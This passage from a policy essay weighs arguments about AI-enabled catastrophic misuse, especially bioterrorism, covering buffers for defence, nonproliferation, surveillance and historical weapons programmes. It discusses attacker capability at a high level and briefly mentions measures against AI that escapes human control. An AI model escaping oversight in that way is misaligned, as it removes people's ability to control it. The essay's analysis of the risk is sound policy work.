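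Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there, and the idea of a fire sweeping the planet would seem absurd to anyone who hadn't studied a lot of chemistry. Once people understood the chemistry, one person could start such a fire. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, and the example isn't evidence that anything similar is possible on Earth. But it shows why a long record of safe discoveries doesn't rule out a catastrophic one, since people on that planet would have had the same record before the fire.

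It is hard to see what could settle the vulnerable world hypothesis because, as Nielsen says, it concerns all possible future technologies, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. By the time of *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen had come to prefer asking how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller groups with far fewer resources. His question is more useful because institutions can change the answer and nobody has to guess which technologies remain undiscovered.

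### What has to be true for the argument to work

Even if some people do want mass harm, Amodei's argument needs three further claims, and a critic can reject any of them.

The argument holds only if lack of knowledge is what stops attackers, and for nuclear weapons it mostly isn't. Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. According to Nielsen, the remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because governments control the fissile material. Amodei believes that biology is different, because materials have become much easier to get while expertise remains scarce. A critic can answer that expertise includes more than instructions, and that someone with excellent instructions may still fail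 for lack of steady hands, equipment or colleagues.

The argument also requires that a small group can do harm on a very large scale. A disease that spreads from person to person could make this possible, since the attackers would not have to reach each victim. Amodei thinks cyberattacks are much less likely than biological attacks to kill people, and certainly would not kill as many, so the argument is weaker in computer security. Even in biology, one objection is that a virus combining the worst traits of known ones may be impossible. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) concedes that nobody knows for sure that such a virus could exist, but he thinks there is a considerable chance.

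Finally, the argument requires defence to lag behind attack. Amodei expects this in biology, where an infectious agent spreads by itself and people rarely organise a response fast enough, though he thinks technology might eventually reverse the advantage. He is more hopeful that defenders could keep up with cyberattacks. Fire is the most persuasive counterexample. Anyone can buy matches, but cities survive because people have invested in fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades. Nielsen acknowledges the force of a similar objection, that societies have usually allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they arose, as they did with damage to the ozone layer. But he thinks this works only if new capabilities arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and he doubts they would have time to adapt to very advanced AI.

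Nielsen accepts all three claims but still doubts restrictions on AI models. He thinks recipes for ruin are very likely, but also that people can quickly and cheaply strip the safeguards from openly released models, and that many organisations will build models without safeguards.

### Whether the argument justifies watching everybody

If one unknown person could destroy a city or start a plague, watching everyone may seem to be the only adequate safeguard. Many people see this as a reason to reject the argument, since an argument that leads to universal surveillance probably contains a mistake.

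Bostrom follows this reasoning to an imagined "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. He chose the Orwellian names deliberately. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. It would need to cover the whole world, because a single country that refused to take part could shelter an attacker whose disease then spread everywhere. He therefore pairs surveillance with much stronger global governance.

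He does not recommend building it. He writes that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against, and he lists some of the dangers, including that surveillance would help despots and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never fall. He claims that a civilisation would need these powers if it wanted a general defence against every possible black ball. This is one reason to want them, but other reasons may outweigh it.

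Bostrom suggests starting with much more modest steps. Governments could track important biological materials and equipment, require suppliers to know their customers, and check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. They could also strengthen the biological weapons convention, protect whistleblowers, and fund work on outbreak monitoring and air filters. Bostrom calls these partial solutions and warns that their protection might be temporary. He gives limited support to secrecy because he considers censorship "at best a stopgap measure" that cannot prevent others from making the same discovery.

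Still, he thinks it might be worth the risk for a government to build a surveillance system before any dangerous discovery is made. He argues that such a discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, which would be too little time to build one. The government could leave most of the system switched off, though he admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". This is the most troubling part of the paper, because he is asking people to accept a known danger, a government with the means to control everyone, as insurance against a discovery that may not exist.

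Surveillance might even create some of the people it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković defends Bostrom against the charge of favouring totalitarian measures, but argues that repression radicalises people and so enlarges the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and invites aliens to invade. The idea is plausible, but a novel cannot show how often this happens. Ćirković would rather reduce radicalisation and map possible technologies so that societies could identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them, though such a map would itself be a serious information hazard.

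Nielsen thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept anything like the panopticon, and suspects there are other solutions. But he asks whether surveillance could detect catastrophic plots while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance" and admits he does not know how to build it.

The surveillance objection is strongest when anyone could make a weapon from common materials. As long as an attack requires something scarce, a government can guard that and leave most people alone. The most capable AI models are scarce in this sense for now, because only a few companies run them. Amodei wants governments to regulate those companies, not the public. He warns that an overreaction to terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state", and he rejects Joy's proposal to give up whole areas of technology. His June 2026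 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones. It also calls for a ban on American agencies buying bulk data about citizens from private companies. Anthropic's accompanying legislative proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply the rules only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

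This is a good answer to the claim that anyone who fears a few attackers must want to watch everybody. It still requires some surveillance, since a company has to inspect harmless requests to find dangerous ones, and Anthropic's 30-day record of traffic covers every user of its strongest models. The answer also fails once anyone can download a model good enough for an attacker's purposes.

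## The case for building defences while capability spreads

Some people accept that a few attackers could cause a catastrophe but doubt that anyone can keep a dangerous capability scarce for long. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on security policy in Washington, argues this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that somebody would attempt them, that society can't reliably prevent them, and that a single one could be catastrophic. Many people conclude that the only answer is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain the capability. Toner thinks a serious attempt to do this indefinitely would fail and would also take away much of people's freedom, so she would put most of the effort into defence.

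### Why a capability gets harder to contain

The best AI models cost more to train each year, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

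Toner therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the most advanced models at the time. Few organisations can build them, so a government can keep track of them. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. To restrict it, a government has to control every model with that ability, and each year more people can afford one. Terrorism belongs with the second kind, because a terrorist only needs a model that is good enough for the attack.

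She compares this with nuclear weapons. Controls on uranium work fairly well because a uranium bomb still requires a lot of highly enriched uranium. If the amount needed kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to visit farms, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that an AI task that requires a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

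Toner calls the time before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples are helping power grid operators rework their security and stockpiling protective equipment against an epidemic. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only to sketch the scale of work she has in mind.

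Much defensive work doesn't involve AI. In a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Helen Toner mentioned how good the FBI is at detecting plots early. She also called it naive to assume that computer security needs no deliberate effort because AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers. A disaffected teenager can try a new model immediately, but thousands of infrastructure operators have to work through very old code. She expects a "dangerous transition period", which she thinks is easier to plan for than permanent danger.

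### What defenders can finish in time

The length of the buffer matters a great deal, as a hypothetical timeline shows. Suppose a company trains a model that could help a novice carry out a serious attack, and defenders start four projects on the same day. The durations are illustrative.

| Project | Months needed | Finished in a 6-month buffer? | In 18 months? | In 36 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
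| Repair flaws in widely used software | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Require DNA suppliers to screen orders | 15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stockpile protective equipment | 24 | No | No | Yes |
| Replace old control software in power and water plants | 48 | No | No | No |

Some defences help before they are complete. A government that has bought half the masks it needs can protect half its hospital staff, but a screening law stops nobody until it comes into force.

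Toner thinks forecasters can lengthen a buffer by spotting a capability before it arrives, and developers can lengthen it by delaying the capability's spread. If testers gave six months' warning and developers delayed open release by another six, an 18-month buffer would become 30 months, long enough to stockpile the equipment. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models able to help novices create known pathogens.

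A delay at the start can make a defence arrive too late. If officials took six months to agree on the screening law, they would finish it in month 21, three months after the 18-month buffer ended. Amodei compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a walking tree who takes a full day to say hello. Toner admits that she wouldn't like society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

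### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who wrote with Howard in 2023, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor recommend a similar policy for a different reason. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that developers can't prevent misuse by working on the model alone, because whether an answer is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful attachment. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline, and the model has no access to the attachment. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, developers would therefore have to stop it from writing emails at all.

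They argue similarly that most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask about biology concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Two years later, Anthropic came close to this when it blocked almost all biology questions in Fable 5. This supports their account of the trade-off, but it also shows that a company can choose to give up legitimate uses to prevent misuse. Many customers will pay for a model that refuses to discuss viruses, although no company would sell one that refused to write emails.

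Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also point out that a company can review the hundreds of requests one account has made much more easily than it can judge each request as it arrives. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others elsewhere, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That seems right, and the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

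In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor turned this into a general case for resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm. The best protections against phishing are email filters, browser warnings and trained staff, which work equally well whether a person or an AI model wrote the message. The same is true of checks on buyers of dangerous biological materials. Policymakers can support such measures without predicting how powerful AI will become.

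They think nonproliferation is brittle by comparison, because one theft of a model's weights, or one discovery that makes training cheaper, could defeat it. Nonproliferation also leaves fewer companies in the market, so a flaw in one model may affect everything built on it, as happened when computer worms exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also object on principle to the state limiting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

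The essay is less convincing when it argues that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk because existing defences will also work against attackers who use AI. Those defences may work equally well against each attacker and still fail more often, because there are more attackers. Suppose a check on DNA orders misses one dangerous order in 100. A single attacker who places one order has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, but if 100 people each try once, independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent.

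### When an intervention is extraordinary

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of what Kapoor and Narayanan had written about jobs, but thought AI's unpredictable dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation. They answered in 2026 with a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which gives three criteria for calling a government intervention extraordinary:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harms that officials expect, before anyone has demonstrated them.
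- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools somebody else might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more fully an intervention meets these criteria, the better the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as mild and export controls on AI chips as modest. They object most to licences for new models and restrictions on open-weight ones.

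The criteria are useful, but they don't separate restriction from resilience as neatly as the essay implies. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of DNA orders. A law requiring it would also be precautionary, and would burden companies that mean no harm. The difference is that the burden is small, so its size probably matters more than the first two criteria suggest.

They also explain why nuclear controls are a poor model. Those controls have required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could enforce them to some extent because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are very hard to get. Software requires no such scarce material. Researchers around the world know the core techniques for building AI systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months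 behind the best ones. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to control open-weight models, then perhaps what researchers publish and where they travel. It would then need similar controls for the next dual-use technology.

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. It also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

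If the gap is only a few months, though, defenders have little time too. In the timeline above, a six-month buffer left time only to repair software. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that governments should start now, before a dangerous model appears. They acknowledge that governments haven't done so because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the American federal government is bad at all of this. A restriction on a few companies may need only a presidential order. They propose improving ordinary policymaking, which would be worth doing anyway but may take longer than building the defences.

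### Which defences, and in what order

Bernardi and colleagues offer a method for finding defences. They divide the path to harm into five stages: developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI safety policy acts on the first two stages. Adaptation, their term for acting on the other three, means avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying its wider effects.

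If a terrorist group wants to use AI to attack a power grid, states can make an attempt less likely by cooperating to detect and prosecute such groups. The grid's operators can use AI to find and repair flaws before the group exploits them. If an attack still succeeds, hospitals with backup power and engineers who have rehearsed restarting the grid can limit the deaths. In the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, each of these three kinds of measure lowers one term. Measures that limit the consequences are easy to neglect, but they can keep a successful attack from becoming a catastrophe.

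Some adaptation happens without planning, but deliberate effort usually helps. Adaptation can also be slow, and Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, credits the idea to Bostrom and describes the aim as speeding up technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it. Suppose again that a weapon would appear in ten years and its remedy in twenty. Doubling the speed of all research would still leave five years in which the weapon existed without a remedy. If enough scientists and money moved to the remedy to produce it in nine years, it would arrive before the weapon.

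A protective technology can make a dangerous technology safer, as the codes that lock nuclear weapons do. It can also shield people from the danger, as airbags do, or replace the dangerous technology, as solar power can replace coal. Sandberg prefers these methods to bans. In his survey of past attempts, bans tended to work when a technology required large, visible facilities and few people wanted it, and to fail when people could develop it cheaply and out of sight and had strong reasons to want it. If Toner is right about costs, a ban on AI models of any given ability might work at first but becomes more likely to fail over time.

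Sandberg also points out an advantage for defenders. When many people could each release something dangerous, it takes only one person's bad judgement for that to happen, but a protective technology may also need only one willing funder, even if many others mistakenly turn it down.

It is hard to know in advance which technologies will protect people. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers had it translated and used it to build a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks such judgements are least reliable for general-purpose technologies. His approach therefore suits vaccines better than AI, which can help with almost anything.

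In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier without handing more power to a central authority. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, because when attack is easy, somebody can pose as everyone's protector and stay in charge for good. Defensive acceleration is meant to address both Howard's fear of concentrated power and Bostrom's fear of the lone attacker. Many of the tools Buterin has in mind, such as vaccines that anyone may copy, are hard to sell at a profit, so he also wants new ways to fund them.

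### How much delay they would accept

These authors all prioritise defence, but they disagree about whether to restrict capabilities in the meantime. *AI as Normal Technology* advised policymakers to reject nonproliferation, with limited exceptions, and to cautiously encourage open models. A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run". Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release their most advanced systems in stages to give society time to adapt, and never saw adaptation as a substitute for restriction. Toner also supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and is glad that companies keep their newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later.

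Buterin would go much further in an emergency. He would start by making people liable for harm, including the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over. If that was too weak, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. He designed this mainly for AI that escapes human control. He makes the same point about time as Toner, calling both measures "temporary stopgaps" because whatever requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

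Kapoor and Narayanan worry that a government that relies on restrictions will neglect everything else, and that its powers will keep growing. That is a good argument against licensing every model, but it hardly applies to a company that waits a year before publishing a model's weights. Waiting requires no new government power and gives defenders an extra year.

### If biology needs longer than the buffer

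A buffer helps little if the defence takes much longer to build than the capability takes to spread. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, argue that this is the situation in biology. They would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Developing a cure for an engineered pathogen would take longer than developing the pathogen, which would multiply in the meantime, and many viruses still have no cure. More time and money don't always produce a defence. The United States spent heavily on the Strategic Defense Initiative, which they also mention, during the Cold War without building a reliable shield against nuclear missiles.

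They propose several layers of nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Companies would protect their model weights well enough to stop terrorists, though not the most capable states, and would give vetted scientists access to abilities withheld from the public. States would also agree never to allow the release of weights for a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

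Chip controls are the plan's answer to the claim that AI has no physical bottleneck, and a reasonable one for training the largest models. But Toner objects that they are useless against somebody with eight processors in a basement, and eight may be enough to run a model whose weights are already public. The plan therefore depends heavily on the agreement about weights, which a single release could defeat.

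Amodei shares the worry about biology, and warns that a major attack could cause millions of casualties (quoted in Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). But he doesn't want to stop AI development. He calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would carry on (quoted in *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, LessWrong). He would let models improve while restricting what they will help the public to do.

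One reply is that defending against a disease doesn't require a cure. Masks and clean air work against viruses that nobody has identified yet, and several partial defences could together stop an outbreak that none of them could stop alone. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If better ventilation halved this to 1.5, and masks and staying at home cut it by a further 40 per cent, each person would infect 0.9 others on average and the outbreak would shrink without a vaccine. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends in much this way, though his story isn't evidence that it would work.

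Kapoor and Narayanan would intervene before an outbreak, by targeting the materials, equipment and practical skill an attacker needs to cause one. Hendrycks and his co-authors would have little reason to object, since they cite the screening of DNA orders as a model for AI companies.

How long a restriction would have to last also matters. If a defence takes ten years and the capability would otherwise spread in two, the restriction has to hold for eight years while the cost of reproducing the capability keeps falling. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" and say that it gives governments time to make society more resilient. Toner's position is similar. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, and that they would have fewer bitter arguments if they said so.

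The replies are good, but they all assume that somebody will use the time to build defences. When Toner's interviewer said that the failure to do much after the last pandemic was a bad sign, she agreed. The objection from biology is therefore a strong reason to lengthen the buffer in that field, even if doing so somewhat burdens researchers, but a weak reason to expect that a restriction could last indefinitely. Anyone who thinks both defences and restrictions will fail is left with something like Joy's proposal not to develop the capability at all.

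## How many people want mass harm, and what has stopped them

Howard, who trusts the well-meaning majority, and Amodei, who fears the few, could accept the same estimate of how many people want mass harm and still disagree about the danger, which also depends on how likely an attempt is to succeed. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* now counts everyone with access to a tool, including the harmless, and *p* is each person's independent chance of attempting a catastrophic attack and succeeding. *p* is the product of the chance that a person makes an attempt and the chance that the attempt succeeds. The numbers below are hypothetical and assume that ten million people have access for a year.

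| | Chance that a person makes an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per cent |
| Only ability rises | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 63 per cent |
| Ability rises, but intent is much rarer | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | 1 per cent |
| Ability rises, and defences improve | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 10 per cent |

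When only ability rises, ten people on average still make an attempt, but each attempt is a hundred times more likely to succeed. If intent is also a hundred times rarer, the risk falls back to 1 per cent. Even if every attempt then succeeded, the risk would be only about 10 per cent, because in most years nobody would try. Deutsch's figure of one in 100 million for the share of people who are seriously dangerous is only a guess, but somebody who believes it can reasonably worry less about what AI models teach.

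The number of well-meaning people with the tool does not by itself affect the risk, so giving it to another ten million people who would never attack anyone would leave every figure in the last column the same. Well-meaning people reduce the risk only by lowering *p* for the people who would attack, for instance by making vaccines, reporting a suspicious colleague or talking someone out of an attack. In the last row, defenders stop nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded, but the risk is still about ten times what it was before the tool arrived.

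Real attackers join groups and copy one another, so they are not independent. The formula is more useful for seeing how ability, intent and defence interact than for making predictions.

### What stopped past attackers

Most of the evidence about people who want mass harm comes from the few who have tried to cause it, because the rest can't be surveyed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had money, laboratories and members with scientific degrees. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (Sørensen, 2026) draws on the most detailed reconstruction of the cult's efforts, led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig. Danzig's team counted at least six attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, all of which failed. The cult grew the wrong strains, couldn't process them properly and never worked out how to spread them. It also kept interrupting the work and destroying its own equipment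 because it feared the police were about to close in.

Aum had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the attack could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, if they had carried out their original plan. Aum wanted to cause mass harm and could get the relevant information, but its biological attacks failed for lack of skill and organisation, and its chemical attack fell short because of poor planning.

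At its peak, Islamic State employed hundreds of people to work on chemical and biological weapons and spent more than $10 million a year on the effort. Sørensen writes that it carried out dozens of chemical attacks, but there is no documented evidence that it had a usable biological weapon.

These groups depended heavily on a few trained members. Chris Quillen, whose book on the subject is due in 2027, argues that scientists rather than leaders drive terrorists' chemical and biological programmes. According to *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026), in the biodefence newsletter Pandora Report, Quillen finds that scientists often propose a programme to improve their own position in the group, then choose the weapon based on their own expertise. An AI model that took the scientist's place would remove the need for a trained member, but if Quillen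 is right, it would also remove the person who tends to suggest such weapons. A leader with the same model might never think to ask about them.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was the largest in history and employed tens of thousands of people, yet it struggled to transfer production of a weapon from one of its own sites to another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how a Russian institute sent samples and extensive instructions for an anthrax weapon to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce it. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the new site took a further three years of tests, and the result still differed from the original.

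A lack of skill delayed the Soviet programme at Stepnogorsk but did not stop it. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* recounts that Soviet scientists eventually made agents that were harder to treat than natural ones. The Soviet Union never chose to use them in its military operations, according to an article in War on the Rocks, which points to disgust, international norms and the danger that a disease would spread back to the attacker. Japan, however, used plague to cause an epidemic in China during the Second World War.

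Cross and Carus argue in a 2025 paper, listed in *Biosecurity 2026* (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), that better biotechnology does not automatically lead governments to start new programmes.

The anthrax letters of 2001, sent to American news organisations and senators, killed five people and are the only fatal case of bioterrorism since the 1980s. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, the army biodefence researcher whom Amodei mentions, sent them. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. Some former colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the anthrax unnoticed. In 2011 a US National Research Council committee that had reviewed the science at the FBI's request found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

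If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the facts, the skill, the materials and a laboratory. People with all of these usually have no wish to cause mass harm, but he did. Closer supervision at work might have stopped him, but restricting an AI model would have done little. If the FBI was wrong, nobody knows what kind of person was responsible, and the case is much weaker evidence that trained insiders are the main danger.

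### The skill that instructions leave out

The problems at Aum and Stepnogorsk were largely problems of tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people who worry about AI define this too narrowly, as laboratory tips that somebody could write down. Some of an expert's skill is unconscious, so the expert cannot explain it. A team also builds up knowledge that no single member fully has, and most of it is lost when the team breaks up. Other knowledge lies in how an organisation divides its work and lets people learn from one another. Secret programmes are bad at this because their precautions against discovery also hinder learning.

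She argues that even detailed advice from an AI model is still explicit knowledge. Users have to adapt it to local equipment and conditions, and a novice cannot tell which parts are wrong. She would therefore aim policy at disrupting the slow work of acquiring skill and fitting the stages of a programme together. Export controls help by forcing a secret programme to make do with mismatched supplies. Even the threat of an inspection can help, since it has led programmes to stop work, move equipment and destroy stocks, whether or not inspectors found anything.

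Vogel's *AI and bio threat assessments* says that AI systems could help analysts spot signs of illicit research in large amounts of data, but can't evaluate the tacit knowledge involved in weapons work, which mattered in past state and non-state programmes. An AI system might therefore overestimate the capability of a group that has collected all the right papers but has nobody who can do the experiments.

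Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a safeguard creates a false sense of security, because much of what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive. They also got guidance on laboratory virology from three 2024 AI models, judged it accurate, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence. The bomber worked with chemicals, and living material is harder to work with. Whether a beginner could follow the models' advice in a laboratory can only be shown by controlled trials, not by conversations with the models.

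People have also long predicted that amateurs would soon catch up. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes an article from 2003 that began, "The advent of the home molecular laboratory is not far off." The paper, from 2014, lists as a myth the fear that hobbyists' knowledge and equipment would soon serve bioterrorists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts AI as the latest in a series of technologies, going back to the 1980s, that people expected to make expertise unnecessary.

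This record is a good reason to doubt that written instructions are enough, but it is weaker evidence about what a patient tutor could do. At Stepnogorsk, the instructions failed, and the staff learned what they lacked from visiting experts who stood beside them and saw what was going wrong. A model that can watch through a camera and answer questions would probably be more useful than written instructions but less useful than those experts.

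### Who is most dangerous

If skill matters this much, governments and trained scientists should be more dangerous than angry amateurs, even though there are far fewer of them. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple model in which an attacker has to complete a chain of independent steps. Powerful attackers are more likely to complete each step but are much rarer than weak ones. In the model, if a biological attack happened, the attacker would probably be powerful, but weaker attackers can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

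Making a weapon simpler to build can increase the danger from loners far more than the danger from a government. As a simplified example, suppose one government and 1,000 loners all try to make the same weapon, which takes five steps. The government has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, and each loner has a 10 per cent chance. The government then succeeds 59 per cent of the time, and the expected number of successful loners is 0.01. If the weapon took only three steps, the government's chance would rise to 73 per cent, while the expected number of successful loners would rise a hundredfold, to one.

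An AI model that did some of the steps for people would therefore help the least capable most, provided it helped with the steps where they fail. Montague (2023) reads Sandberg and Nelson as concluding that amateurs and disgruntled students, as a class, make up most of the danger. He notes their own warning that a single step much harder than the others might overturn their conclusion. In their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson make this claim only for cases where few steps are needed, and the history suggests that a biological weapon still takes many.

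### Why so few people try

Difficulty only partly explains why attacks are rare, because many people who could attempt one never do. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that people should start by asking why there is so little terrorism of any kind. His answer was that most people are busy and don't want to commit it.

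Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who said that biological weapons are bad weapons. An attacker can't easily aim a virus, control when it spreads, or protect friends from it without revealing the plan. For almost any practical aim, a gun, a bomb or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so Olvera doubts that it has yet given anyone much reason to switch to biological weapons. This reasoning applies to people with a specific goal, but much less to the person Amodei has in mind, who simply wants as many deaths as possible.

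Olvera also asked two experts how many Americans have the ability and the access to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, or up to 30,000 including private industry. Montague estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice somebody using a laboratory at night.

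Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and assumed that one in ten had a crucial piece of know-how, that one laboratory in ten had the right equipment, and that one person in 100 could work unsupervised for long enough. If an AI model gave all of them the know-how, his estimate would rise from between 40 and 70 people to between 400 and 700. It would rise no further because a model cannot provide an unsupervised laboratory. On these assumptions, supervision and lack of equipment stop more people than lack of know-how does.

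The people who want to cause mass harm are even harder to count. AI companies see some of what their users ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes five such cases, but Anthropic told reporters that work on a new vaccine can look much like work on a weapon, and that it had chosen to err on the side of caution. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that nobody announces a wish to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way". The true number could be lower or higher than five, because some of these users may have been harmless, and other people with bad intentions may have gone unnoticed or used a different company's model.

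### A bet on a million casualties

Martin Rees, the British astrophysicist who had debated Deutsch, offered a bet on the website Long Bets that a single biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties. They had to occur within six months of each other, in a period that began before the end of 2020. Steven Pinker accepted in 2017, with a stake of $400 and the winnings going to charity.

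In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an essay the two wrote together, Rees argued that no government could enforce rules on biotechnology worldwide, any more than it can enforce drug laws, and that one disaster is too many if the damage spreads around the globe. Pinker replied that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He added that complicated plots tend to fail through accidents, incompetence, betrayal or surveillance.

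Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men immediately agreed to wait for better evidence.

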